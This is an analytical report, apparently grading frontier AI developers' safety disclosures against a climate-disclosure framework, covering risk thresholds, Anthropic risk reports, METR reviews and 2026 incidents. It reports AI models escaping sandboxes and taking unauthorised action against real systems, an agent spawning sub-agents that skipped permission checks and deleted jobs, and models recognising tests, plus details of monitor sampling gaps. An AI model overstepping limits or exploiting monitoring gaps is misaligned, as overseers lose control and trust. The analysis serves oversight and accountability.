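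The halted release costs 6 × $200 million, or $1.2 billion. Larkfield covers $500 million of this by postponing its next training run and takes the remaining $700 million from its reserves. Unless Larkfield decides in advance to protect the safety budget, managers under pressure might cut it first, since safety research rarely brings in revenue the same year. Staff would probably keep using the blocked model internally, so monitoring of that use would have to continue in full.

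Larkfield can cope with any one of these futures, though with some sacrifice. It should also consider what happens if two of them arrive together. Suppose progress speeds up and the test fails without Larkfield noticing. Larkfield would release the model after six months, believing the model was below the threshold, and the public would have access to dangerous capabilities for four months before the safeguards were ready.

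This is the severe scenario, the closest in Larkfield's analysis to the TCFD's 2°C scenario. Financial and impact materiality also diverge most here. Larkfield would earn the $800 million it would have given up if the test had worked, so its accounts would look better for a while, even as the danger to the public grew.

In an honest disclosure, Larkfield would admit that its plan isn't resilient in this case and say what has to change. It could start work on the safeguards four months earlier and run a second test with different methods. If the changes cost $50 million, readers can compare that sum with the danger the changes remove, and check in the next report whether Larkfield made them.

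Larkfield could keep the most sensitive details out of the published version by giving ranges and describing safeguards only by type. Estimates of costs this far ahead are largely guesswork, but the TCFD accepted descriptions in words instead of figures from companies new to scenario analysis. Even without the last column, readers would learn more about resilience from the table than from any passage in the three developers' frameworks.

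### The Strategy (c) scores

Larkfield's disclosure would score 3 because the company carried out an analysis and reported the results. The real developers' scores are provisional minimums, as they are for the other items.

| Developer | Strategy (c), resilience under different futures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | **1.** It makes commitments for three competitive situations, but does not test whether its plan would hold up in them. |
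| OpenAI | **1.** It explains how it could respond to a less careful competitor, but considers no other future in any detail. |
| Google DeepMind | **1.** It acknowledges that some safeguards depend on wider adoption, and that faster progress could shrink its safety buffer. It does not work out the consequences. |

Anthropic's 1 is the easiest of these scores to dispute. Its commitments are specific about what it would do, so a coder who applied the scale literally would give it a 2. OpenAI could claim a 2 for its three conditions on the same grounds. Both get a 1 here because they leave out the item's main subject, which is also why Google DeepMind got a 1 under Governance (b). A stricter coder could give all three a 0, since none reports testing its strategy against even one alternative future.

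## What the documents say about risk management

Developers write safety frameworks mainly to manage risk, so they disclose more under this pillar than under any other. The pillar's three items are assessing risks, limiting them, and connecting that work with how the company handles its other risks, such as lawsuits and gaps in its insurance.

### How each developer assesses a risk

Anthropic begins with threat models, which describe how a particular harm could come about. Anthropic's policy has four: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in key fields. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic took each of them through roughly the same steps:

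1. Describe how its models could contribute to the harm, and how likely and how serious that would be.
2. Choose the models that matter most, usually the most capable ones.
3. Summarise what those models can do, drawing largely on their system cards.
4. Describe the safeguards.
5. Rate the risk twice, once for what Anthropic adds to the danger from other developers and once for a world in which every developer had similar models and practices.
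6. Set out plans for monitoring the risk, and compare the situation with Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

The second rating in step 5 is a useful check on the marginal risk argument, because a company can't lower it by pointing to a careless competitor.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk category only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open new routes.

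Google DeepMind's process has five stages, from identifying a risk to accepting what remains of it. For cyberattacks, the company might first work out which attacks could do severe damage, then test how much a model without safeguards could help with them. It would then add filters and restrict access, estimate what a determined attacker could still achieve, and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A model at a Tracked or Critical Capability Level must pass this last stage before release.

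Risk managers in other industries use a similar process, and they call the risk before safeguards "inherent risk". Assessing the risk before and after safeguards shows how much a company depends on them. For example, if a model is dangerous without its filters and acceptable with them, a broken filter is a serious problem.

### The thresholds compared

The table paraphrases the thresholds for the four kinds of harm that the frameworks have most in common. The Google DeepMind column follows version 3.0 of its framework, which the company amended in April 2026.

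| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training. New weapons: can stand in for scarce world-leading specialists. | High: meaningful help for novices with known weapons. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people. | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
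| Cyberattack | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided. | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research staff, or AI progress doubles in pace | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research. | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or could do the work of a Google AI research team at similar cost |
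| Misalignment | A widely trusted system with enough access and autonomy to make serious sabotage plausible | No tracked threshold; undermining safeguards is a research category | Enough awareness and reasoning that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control |

The developers agree most closely on weapons, though they use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a team that has the model with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a year is a good idea because a developer that compared each model only with the one before could find a small increase every time and never notice the total increase.

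The missing entry for cyberattack is the most surprising part of the table. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its ability to exploit security flaws, even though no threshold in its policy required this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the August report, concludes that cyber risk drove more of the changes than anything else, despite having no chapter or rating. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them anyway. Anthropic's decisions on cyber risk may well have been right, but nobody could have predicted them from its policy.

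In May, Anthropic also changed its threshold for new weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic reported in August that its models may give such attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models might therefore have met the old threshold.

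The new version is reasonable, since a good textbook could also "significantly help". But thezvi worries that it leaves out routes to a weapon that don't depend on replacing an expert. More generally, he expects a developer to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it hasn't. If he is right, readers learn less from the thresholds than from the developer's judgement in each case.

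### What happens at a threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added safety reviews between research, internal use and release. In its November post, OpenAI says it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about whether a model is aligned. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, which is a more demanding test than checking the setup.

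Anthropic plans to address the risk of new biological and chemical weapons by extending its existing protections to more uses of its models. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND.

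Anthropic acknowledges that it does not protect its models against the most capable state attackers, and says no frontier developer does. It lists ten security measures in the August report, but redacts the caveats on six without saying which.

The company also described its review of new models before internal use. For Model 2, it began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. The review is much shorter than the one before a public release, and most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. thezvi welcomes the practice but points out that internal use may be the most dangerous stage, in which case the longer review comes too late.

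### The August ratings

The February ratings in this table come from Anthropic's own summary, and the August ones from published accounts of the second report.

| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low |
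| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The security blogger describes the rating for automated research as unchanged, but Anthropic's February summary gives it as "very low". Whether or not the rating changed, Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones, according to a Benzinga story republished by Webull.

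All four threat models now have the same rating, apart from the note about uncertainty, so the ratings don't show which risk is greatest. thezvi is inclined to rate misalignment as medium.

The argument behind the misalignment rating is more systematic than the rating itself. Anthropic divides the risk into three types:

- misalignment it already knows about
- unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, which it calls pervasive
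- unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances

For each type, it considers three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total risk is the sum of the three results. Suppose Anthropic believes its monitoring and other controls prevent 90 percent of the harm from one type, but they prevent only 80 percent. Then 20 percent of the harm gets through instead of 10, and the risk from that type is twice as high as Anthropic thought. Anthropic supports each factor in the formula with claims such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated" rather than with numbers.

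thezvi accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure what goes into it. He also disputes the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If a model were misaligned across many situations and nobody had noticed, he argues, the safeguards that depend on noticing would probably have failed already. This is a strong objection, although some controls, such as limits on what a model can access, work even if nobody suspects anything.

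The argument also relies on a list of eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting its successors' training data. Anthropic argues that the list is sufficient, but thezvi replies that showing eight known pathways to be safe is weak evidence about a ninth that nobody thought of.

Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. The blogger attributes the change mainly to the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5, which removed the usual safeguards and allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, models took unauthorised action against real targets. The tests took place in late July, after the report's coverage ended on 15 July, but Anthropic was right to consider them anyway.

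The decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to an unusual appendix to the assessment. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions, which took 24 minutes. The model wrote that the draft was largely faithful, but that one section was more reassuring than the evidence supported. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, The Next Web reports. A model's review of the company that trained it isn't independent, but this one alerted readers to an incident they would not otherwise have known about.

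### The failures Anthropic reported

The August report is most informative about what went wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, but many of the checks would not have stopped even someone seeking to make a known weapon.

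The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the filters and also the record of what they would have flagged, so the usual reviewers had nothing to examine. Anthropic later had another model search everything the contractors had written:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 |
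| Left for staff to read | 62 |

Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is reassuring, but it depends on the search model having correctly identified dangerous conversations.

Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open. It now says it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and has corrected its February rating for known weapons to "low". It also believes similar unknown problems are now more likely. Both admissions are valuable because a company could easily have fixed the setting without correcting the old rating.

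Anthropic learned of a second problem with the contractor platforms in April 2026, when an outsider reported that contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes, but it had been possible for several weeks without the company's own monitoring detecting it.

Monitoring also failed in a case inside Anthropic. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the problem, though monitoring still doesn't cover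 every employee or every use of sensitive systems.

Even where monitoring exists, it often covers only a small sample. Anthropic's more thorough monitor reads 25 percent of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the monitor picks transcripts at random, three similar incidents in the 25 percent group give it a better than even chance of reading at least one. In the 0.2 percent group, it would take about 350:

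1 − 0.998³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50

The thorough monitor is more likely to read a transcript if a simpler monitor flags it first. However, reading a transcript doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. A second stage removes false alarms so that researchers have only about 50 cases a week to review, but thezvi notes that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* claims that the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all happened in the 0.2 percent group. That is probably true only of Anthropic's own tests, since the UK institute ran its tests separately.

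### METR's review of the February report

METR examined Anthropic's February assessment of automated research, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk in this area, and found the evidence inadequate. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to distinguish between models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

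The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though everyone thought there was a substantial chance. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage.

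They found other problems with the survey. Employees could see from its title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and the main question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers but didn't follow up in the same way with employees who gave reassuring ones. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

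One of the five people never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. Anthropic replied in correspondence that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct its public report and wrote an updated review on that assumption. In it, METR dropped the objection but still called the evidence inadequate.

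METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Disclosure can fail even when its conclusion is correct, because a reader who had only Anthropic's report would have had to take the rating on trust.

The review also shows how quickly these assessments go out of date. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. A month before publication, Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that neither the February report nor the review covered.

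Some of METR's concerns seem to have influenced the August report, or at least to have matched Anthropic's own. METR wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. In August, Anthropic looked at several of those fields, including robotics, biotechnology and energy. It also added a test based on past internal research problems, so it relied less on opinion. But its estimate of how much AI had sped up robotics research came from a single interview, an even smaller sample than 16.

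Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's October review of the August misalignment section as "relatively lightweight". According to thezvi's heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR again questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

### Where the companies disclosed the 2026 incidents

Several incidents in 2026 involved real systems outside the AI companies. Anthropic's August report reflects some of them, but the company's fullest account of four is in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. In each of the four, a testing partner told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The model then gained unauthorised access to someone else's system.

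Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth because its search had overlooked some transcripts with internet access, and found it in August while preparing material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, without knowing about the incident. Anthropic might have given the same rating anyway, because the model believed it was in a simulation. But the case weakens one of the company's main reassurances, that its monitoring would reveal a serious problem. thezvi points out that Anthropic found the first three incidents only in a search prompted by events at OpenAI.

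OpenAI mainly disclosed its incidents in separate reports and posts. The Hugging Face breach had its own technical report, and the November post on managing risk describes what changed afterwards. OpenAI also replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after the breach and knew what it had to catch.

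The September incident was a better test because it was new. A model in training gained access to the internet, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. Someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI reports both that containment failed and that monitoring worked, and readers need both facts to judge several layers of protection.

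System cards may themselves contain warnings. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi argues that the Astra system card should alarm anyone who reads it carefully. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October and said that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough. But a card about Astra is an awkward place to report a breach involving several models or a filter that failed across a whole platform.

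When Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap, it said it hoped other developers would check for the same problem. The Next Web wrote at the time that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon came out later, and if it describes a safeguard that failed, that would count in Google's favour.

OpenAI and Google may have reported no similar failure because they had none, or because they had one and did not find or publish it. Anthropic found its own gap only after eleven months, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. It would be wrong to treat Anthropic as the least careful company for reporting the most mistakes.

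### Links to the rest of the company's risk management

The TCFD wanted the whole company to consider climate risk in its planning, rather than leave it to a few specialists. For an AI developer, a good answer to Risk management (c) might explain that the company added the filter failure to its main risk register, that internal auditors then checked similar settings, and that the finance team estimated the possible legal costs.

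The safety documents cover this only in part. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, following an approach aligned with ISO 27001, an international information security standard. The council would also have reviewed whether security met the company's contractual and legal obligations. This is the sort of link the TCFD had in mind, but Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, and they cover only security.

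Data retention shows why the link matters. Anthropic intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Some customers have arrangements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, and the security blogger wonders whether the heavily regulated ones among them will leave. A measure that reduces catastrophic risk could therefore create a commercial risk. Someone at Anthropic presumably has to weigh the two, and a passage explaining how they do so would earn a higher score.

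OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework connects safety practices to legal requirements, and Google DeepMind mentions legal and compliance reviews alongside safety reviews. Neither company explains how its safety findings affect insurance or financial planning.

Anthropic makes the connection much more clearly in its registration statement, filed publicly on 26 October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic covers the four cybersecurity incidents in the filing and admits that monitoring doesn't reach every deployment. The list of risks runs to about 100 pages, according to *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, from the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber. Anthropic warns that incidents could lead to lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and damage to its reputation even if they cause no real harm, and that insurers might not cover catastrophic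 ones.

These warnings became relevant to many shareholders when Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). But a securities filing doesn't count towards the scores, and this one shows only that safety problems could hurt the business. A reader still can't tell whether the people who write the Risk Report and the people who manage the company's finances work from the same assessment.

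### The Risk management scores

Google DeepMind gets a 3 for Risk management (a) because Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the framework in October, a specific action within the period. It gets a 2 for (b) because Google describes Argon's safeguards but doesn't clearly explain how well they worked, although a coder who counted the safeguards as something done in the period could give it a 3. Anthropic gets only a 1 for (c) because the Executive Risk Council is an old, non-binding plan. All nine scores are again provisional minimums, and the financial notes are blank.

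| Developer | Risk management (a), assessing risks | Risk management (b), managing risks | Risk management (c), links to other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **3.** It rated four threat models in August 2026 and corrected an earlier rating. | **3.** It reported an eleven-month filter failure and how it investigated the consequences. | **1.** It described a council to oversee security risks, but not how catastrophic risk fits into company-wide planning. |
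| OpenAI | **3.** It found in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. | **3.** It paused training and reported how it had changed its containment and monitoring. | **1.** It connects its safety practices to legal requirements, but not to insurance or finance. |
| Google DeepMind | **3.** Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the framework in October 2026. | **2.** Google describes Argon's filters and its programme for trusted users. | **1.** It mentions legal and compliance reviews, without explaining how they fit together with safety reviews. |

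## What the documents measure

Metrics (a) covers the numbers behind ratings such as "low". Metrics (b), the substitute for greenhouse gas emissions, covers only results on tests that developers share.

### Results for the latest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable, which is open to everyone, has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

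The table compares results for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's figures come from *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's discussion of the system card, and from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from its own announcement and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

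| Risk area | Mythos 5.2 | Astra | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Work done with the model would take an estimated 15 working days without it | No figure found | No |
| Cyberattack | ExploitGym: 341 of 869 tasks. CVE Rediscovery: 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws. | ExploitGym: 42.4%. ExploitBench: 100%. | In part |
| Going beyond permitted limits | 3.1% of scenarios | 0% of cases | No |
| Automated AI research | Capabilities improving 1.88 times as fast as before | No figure found | No |

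Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also contains scores, but by early December we had found no Argon results on any of the tests in the table.

Anthropic's biology figure is based on opinion. Teams used the model on two scientific tasks, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders estimated how long the work would have taken without it. For Opus 5.5, released in September, they estimated 8.4 days. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished one task within 16 hours unaided, and 14 said the same of the other. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for new weapons, but wants to know what number would have crossed it.

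The results on exceeding limits look similar but come from different tests. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not make clear whether Astra also ran without them. The number of cases also matters, because zero failures in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent, similar to the rate for Mythos 5.2.

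Comparing one developer's models with each other is safer. On Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, so the new model's 3.1 percent is a large improvement. But the new model also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests.

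Safeguards complicate even these comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports testing the model as an agent without the extra safeguards the company applies in production. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic tested. Customers presumably have more protection, but this result doesn't show how much more.

Developers also revise their figures. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier run. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, according to the card's list of changes (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone comparing Astra with a later model has to check that both were evaluated on the same version of each test.

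### Comparing the three developers on cyberattacks

Cyberattack is the most promising area for comparison because Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Mythos 5.2 solved 39.2 percent of the tasks and Astra scored 42.4 percent, so Astra seems slightly better.

But the two companies may have run the test differently. OpenAI probably used a different set of tasks or averaged several runs, because no whole number of tasks out of 869 rounds to 42.4 percent (368 gives 42.3 and 369 gives 42.5). Scores on this kind of test also depend on the tools, time and number of attempts a model gets. One of these differences could easily account for a gap of 3 percentage points. ExploitBench doesn't help compare the models, since Astra has a perfect score and thezvi considers the test essentially saturated for Mythos 5.2, meaning that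 scores are too close to the maximum to separate strong models.

The ExploitGym scores also measure what the models can do, which is more than most users can get them to do. When a user asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit, the request is blocked and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 answers instead. OpenAI blocked exploit creation when it launched Astra and planned to give trusted users wider access later. An attacker's chances of success depend heavily on how well those blocks work.

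Anthropic gives one figure for its blocks. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. The company says the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security. If so, the drop is mostly in false alarms, but the percentage alone can't distinguish this from more dangerous requests getting through.

The developers' conclusions are no easier to compare. OpenAI found that Astra meets the company's Critical threshold (*Safety overview*, 2026). Anthropic uses cyber tiers that are separate from the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second tier. A model reaches that tier if it can conduct cyber operations entirely by itself, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access. The two models had similar scores on a test of the same name but received different verdicts,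 and a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the models, the definitions or the companies' judgement.

The comparison fails sooner for Google, which publishes no score on either test. Even if it did, the score would be hard to relate to Google's own threshold, which depends on how much expected harm a model adds.

### Measures of the company

Test scores and refusal rates describe a model, but they don't show whether the company would notice if something went wrong. To judge that, readers need figures such as how much internal use the company monitors and how long it takes to detect a failure. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a few of these figures.

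| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Four cases in which a model gained unauthorised access during tests, after a search of about 481 million transcripts | No count of its own found; California alleges 80 incidents |
| Internal use monitored | The thorough monitor reads 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use | No figure found |
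| Time to detect a failure | About 11 months for the missing biological filters | 15 minutes for the model that reached the internet in September |
| Resources for safety | No figure found | New monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing power |

No equivalent figures for Google had turned up by early December. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI don't support ranking the two companies. Anthropic's eleven months and OpenAI's 15 minutes concern very different failures, since the first was a wrong setting that nobody was looking for and the second was a sudden event during training. OpenAI's 20 percent is the overhead of one safeguard, not the share of the company's resources that goes to safety.

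A count of incidents also needs a note on how hard the company looked, because a company that searched less would report fewer.

Anthropic describes some company-level measures in words where numbers would be more useful. Its April assessment of Mythos Preview said that staff used the model "heavily" for coding and generating data, but didn't give an amount. Anthropic also said it had not quantified how well it detects flaws in training environments before using them, though its checks had found many and missed some. This admission is useful because a count of only the flaws found would have looked impressive.

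METR, an outside group, has come closer to a common measurement of internal use. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Because this is METR's finding, it goes in the remainder and does not count toward the companies' disclosures under Metrics (b). But METR's access suggests that competitors will let the same outsider examine their unreleased models.

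### How Anthropic would measure a doubling of progress

Anthropic's most ambitious company-level measure is its test for "dramatic acceleration", the doubling in pace that would meet its threshold for automated AI research. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects this pace.

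Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a calculation. In a normal year, a developer might use 3 times as much computing power and find methods that are 3 times as efficient. Together, these are worth as much as a ninefold increase in computing power, which Anthropic calls the "effective scaleup". To double the rate of progress, the developer has to fit two such years into one:

One normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

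Two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81

The answer is 81 rather than 18 because each year's improvement multiplies the one before. Ninefold growth spread evenly over a year is about 20 percent a month, and 81-fold growth is about 44 percent a month.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double progress, and extending its example shows why. Suppose AI doubles the pace at which researchers improve efficiency, so that efficiency rises ninefold in a year instead of threefold, while computing power still grows threefold. The total gain is 27-fold, or only one and a half normal years of progress. Two normal years of progress would be an 81-fold gain. With the same growth in computing power, that would require efficiency to rise 27-fold, three times its usual pace.

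Developers can't measure effective scaleup directly. They know how much computing power they used but have to infer the rest from what their models can do. Anthropic tracks this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on one scale. It then has to decide what the normal trend was, whether a strong new model is a single jump or the start of a steeper trend, and how much of the change is due to AI. Anthropic first described recent progress as a single jump, but in the Mythos 5.2 card it says a change of slope now fits better.

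The tests are also becoming less informative. Anthropic has said in a system card that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. METR, too, is finding it harder to measure the research abilities of publicly available models, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Three answers in one week

In November 2026 several accounts conflicted on whether Anthropic had met this test. Early in the month, the company wrote in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to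 speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Four days later, Anthropic said in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model was not doubling its rate of progress. It estimated a factor of 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave 2 or more. The next day, it updated its registration statement to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

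These last two statements are consistent because the policy covers both expected and observed progress. But thezvi is right that an estimate of 1.88 with an upper bound of 2.28 doesn't rule out 2. Anthropic put the more important conclusion in a document for investors, so someone who read only the system card would have missed it.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9 once it included recent internal models, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders who can test only released models would have found less acceleration. METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic assessed in its August Risk Report had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks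 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

Staff surveys gave a much larger number, with employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating badly, but even if 12 is accurate, progress could merely double. Suppose researchers' own work takes 55 percent of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 45. If the researchers become 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of its original time, or about half.

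Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster, and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He has a point, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage.

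### Why AI hazards have no common unit

Companies can add up their emissions of different greenhouse gases because they all trap heat. Scientists compare the gases by how much heat a tonne of each traps over a century, so a tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It makes little difference who emitted the gas, or where, and a company that halves its emissions roughly halves its contribution to warming.

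The danger from an AI model depends on who uses it, what they want, which safeguards they face and what other help they could get. Harm also does not fall in proportion to a test score. If a jailbreak works 1 percent of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Halving the success rate to 0.5 percent lowers that chance only to 39 percent, and the attacker can raise it again by making more attempts.

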